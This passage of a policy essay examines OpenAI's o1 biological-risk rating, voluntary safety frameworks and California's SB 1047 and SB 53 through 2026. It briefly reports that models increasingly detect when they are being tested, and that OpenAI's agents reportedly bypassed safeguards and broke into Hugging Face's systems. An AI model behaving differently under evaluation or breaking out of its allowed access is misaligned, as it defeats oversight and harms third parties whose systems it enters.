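OpenAI's tests reasonably supported the claim about experts. OpenAI called the risk limited, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks o1 alone justified a new law, but a less convincing answer to Bengio, who was worried that the ratings were rising. In *AI can learn to think before it speaks*, a November 2024 Financial Times column, Bengio (2024) wrote that o1 had moved from low to medium on OpenAI's scale, and that medium was the "highest acceptable level according to the company". Since laws take a long time to pass and come into force, a legislature that waits for a high rating will probably act too late.

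Events over the next ten months supported what he had said about the ratings. The Center for AI Safety wrote in autumn 2024 that a high rating "may not be far off". In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, more than five months before California's first law on such models took effect.

It is less clear whether the danger itself has grown as fast. In June 2025, Bengio told Criddle in a Financial Times interview, *“Godfather” of AI calls out latest models for lying to users*, that AI systems might be able to help build "extremely dangerous bioweapons" as soon as the following year. But OpenAI's High designation was a precaution, and the large laboratory trial of 2026 did not settle how much AI helps novices. Bengio was right that companies would soon be unable to rule out that their models could seriously help novices, but nobody has yet shown that novices can turn this help into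 a weapon.

### Whether voluntary rules were enough

The o1 rating is awkward evidence for the claim that voluntary rules fail, because OpenAI tested o1 for biological risk and published the result under rules it had written itself. No law required it to do either, and without those rules Bengio would have had no rating to cite.

But following the rules required little sacrifice from OpenAI in this case, because a medium rating let it release the models on schedule. A voluntary rule is harder to follow when it would delay a valuable product, and Bengio doubted that companies would do so. In his November column, he wrote that they had "powerful economic incentives" to cut corners on safety as they raced towards human-level AI, and that OpenAI might have an interest in keeping concerns low. The sceptics who saw OpenAI's warnings as marketing suspected that it wanted to raise concern. Both suspicions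 are reasons to want someone outside the company to check its ratings.

William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years, argued for outside checks in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024, four days after the newspaper's story. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he called o1 "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk". It was the first by OpenAI's own ratings, but those ratings could not establish that it was the first among all companies' models. He then described the finding accurately, in wording close to OpenAI's system card, and did not mention the Financial Times.

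Saunders gave OpenAI credit for pioneering some of this testing, but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" and might miss dangerous capabilities in later models. His argument doesn't depend on o1 being very dangerous. If careful testing is the only way to notice such a capability, a company that rushes its tests may release a more dangerous model without knowing it.

He also testified that, for long periods, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The medium rating for o1 did not trigger the framework's extra security against theft.

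Saunders asked Congress for mandatory testing by third parties before and after release, with the results shared, as well as an independent oversight body and legal protection for whistleblowers. He supported a federal framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. His prepared statement did not mention SB 1047.

The case against relying on voluntary rules grew stronger in April 2025, when Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to, in some cases, days. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Shorter testing is not necessarily worse, but nobody outside OpenAI could require it to show that the faster tests were as good.

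Days later, OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. Persuasion was the other category in which o1 had scored medium. The new framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

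OpenAI had reasons for these changes, and the revision was stricter on biology in some respects. But the changes show that when rules are voluntary, the company they apply to can also rewrite them, and competition gives it a motive to do so.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with some modified versions of them. It targeted "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere. OpenAI's ratings follow much the same principle, since they depend on what a model adds to existing resources.

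The bill would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model and make sure they could shut the model down. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent that. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers would also have had to publish a redacted version of the protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could have sued developers that broke the law.

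SB 1047 would probably not have stopped OpenAI from releasing o1. It could not have taken effect until January 2025, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether o1 was large enough to be covered. Even if it was, OpenAI would have made the first judgement about the model's risk, and it had judged that risk to be limited. The main difference is that OpenAI would have had to answer to an auditor and the attorney general for that judgement, whereas its own framework made it answerable only to its leadership and board.

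Wiener defended the bill in much the same way. OpenAI opposed it in an August 2024 letter, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules on national security risks. Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024) that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, and that the bill asked companies to do the safety testing they had already promised to do. He also pointed to support from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence.

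OpenAI's position was awkward because it was asking the public to trust a framework that it did not want California to enforce. But it was not contradictory, because a company can think its own safety tests are worthwhile and still object to a state making them legal duties, particularly when the methods are new and other states may write different rules.

OpenAI's rival Anthropic was more favourable. After legislators amended the bill in August, Anthropic wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh" its costs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted this judgement in his own endorsement, *In Support of SB 1047*, which also listed Elon Musk among the bill's supporters. In backing the bill, Aaronson disagreed with OpenAI, where he used to work.

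Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford University, opposed the bill. She argued that it would make developers liable for other people's misuse of their models, and would hurt academic research and open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Bengio replied in Fortune that the bill applied only to the largest models and let developers assess their own risks. These provisions made the bill less burdensome but also weaker, since a law that begins with self-assessment only partly solves the problem of companies grading themselves.

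### Newsom's veto

The legislature voted on the bill in the last week of August 2024, as Brice (2024) had reported it would in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*. OpenAI released o1 two weeks later, so neither the rating nor the newspaper's story could have affected the vote. They could still have influenced Governor Gavin Newsom, who had not yet decided whether to sign the bill. He vetoed it on 29 September, and his letter explaining the decision does not mention o1.

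Newsom objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation had co-sponsored the bill, quoted his argument that a law covering "only the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

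The o1 release partly supports the point about size. OpenAI also rated o1-mini, the smaller and cheaper model, medium risk for weapons. A threshold based on training costs could miss such a model, although SB 1047 might have covered it if OpenAI had derived it from a larger one.

The complaint about settings applies less well to biological weapons. It makes sense for software that helps doctors or judges make decisions, because the danger depends on where people use it. But a person seeking help with a weapon could use an ordinary chatbot at home, so a law based on high-risk settings would miss this misuse.

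Newsom agreed with Bengio that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might need its own rules. But he disputed that this bill would reduce the danger without unacceptable drawbacks. The rating of o1 could not resolve that dispute, because it was evidence about a model's capabilities rather than about how well a law would work.

Wiener called the veto a "missed opportunity", while the investor Marc Andreessen celebrated it. So did Reid Hoffman and Ron Conway, who were major donors to Newsom and had financial interests in AI companies.

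### SB 53 and the debate in 2026

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating the most advanced models. They reported in June 2025. A press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener quotes their finding that evidence of AI contributing to CBRN risks "for novices" had grown even since their March draft. They recommended that the state begin with transparency, reports of serious incidents and whistleblower protection.

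Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put those recommendations into law. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new advanced model at release, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. The catastrophic risks they must address include a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

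For a comparable model, SB 53 would now require a large developer to publish much of what OpenAI published voluntarily about o1. A developer may still change its framework, but must publish the new version and explain any important change within 30 days. Wiener's office said the law "codifies these voluntary commitments". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Both descriptions are fair, as SB 53 does not require annual outside audits or prohibit the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

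In its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described critics' view that the evidence was too limited to justify regulation and that early rules could stifle innovation. The committee responded by quoting the International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by Bengio, which acknowledged that acting early might prove unnecessary but warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. A disclosure law is a sensible response to this uncertainty because it is less burdensome than a ban and produces some of the missing evidence. However, it gives much less protection if a developer discloses a serious danger and releases the model anyway.

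Bengio's view had changed little by 2026. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about a new edition of the international report, he said that companies' efforts to reduce risk were lagging, even though the report found that their safety commitments had expanded. The report also concluded that AI's progress in science had increased the threat of new biological weapons. It found that models were becoming harder to test because they increasingly detected when they were being studied, which is a problem for both voluntary and compulsory testing.

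The journalist Shakeel Hashim made a similar complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. He accepted that the model might be perfectly safe, but objected that the public was "at the mercy of a private company grading its own homework". He argued that no developer should decide whether its own model was safe to release.

OpenAI's position has changed the most. In 2024, it opposed SB 1047, a California bill, partly because it preferred federal rules. In September 2026, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the company's leaders were calling for a stronger SB 53 after an attack that summer. The same month, OpenAI said it wanted Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Until then, it would support state bills, including AB 1864, a California proposal for safeguards against AI-enabled biological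 threats.

Wiener told Mission Local that events had proved the critics of SB 1047 wrong. Much of the new pressure, however, came from concerns about computer security, not biology. That September, Wiener and the lawmakers behind similar laws in New York and Illinois asked AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Wiener's office, linked the request to reports that OpenAI's agents had bypassed safeguards and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The lawmakers wanted a voluntary agreement that independent outsiders would verify.
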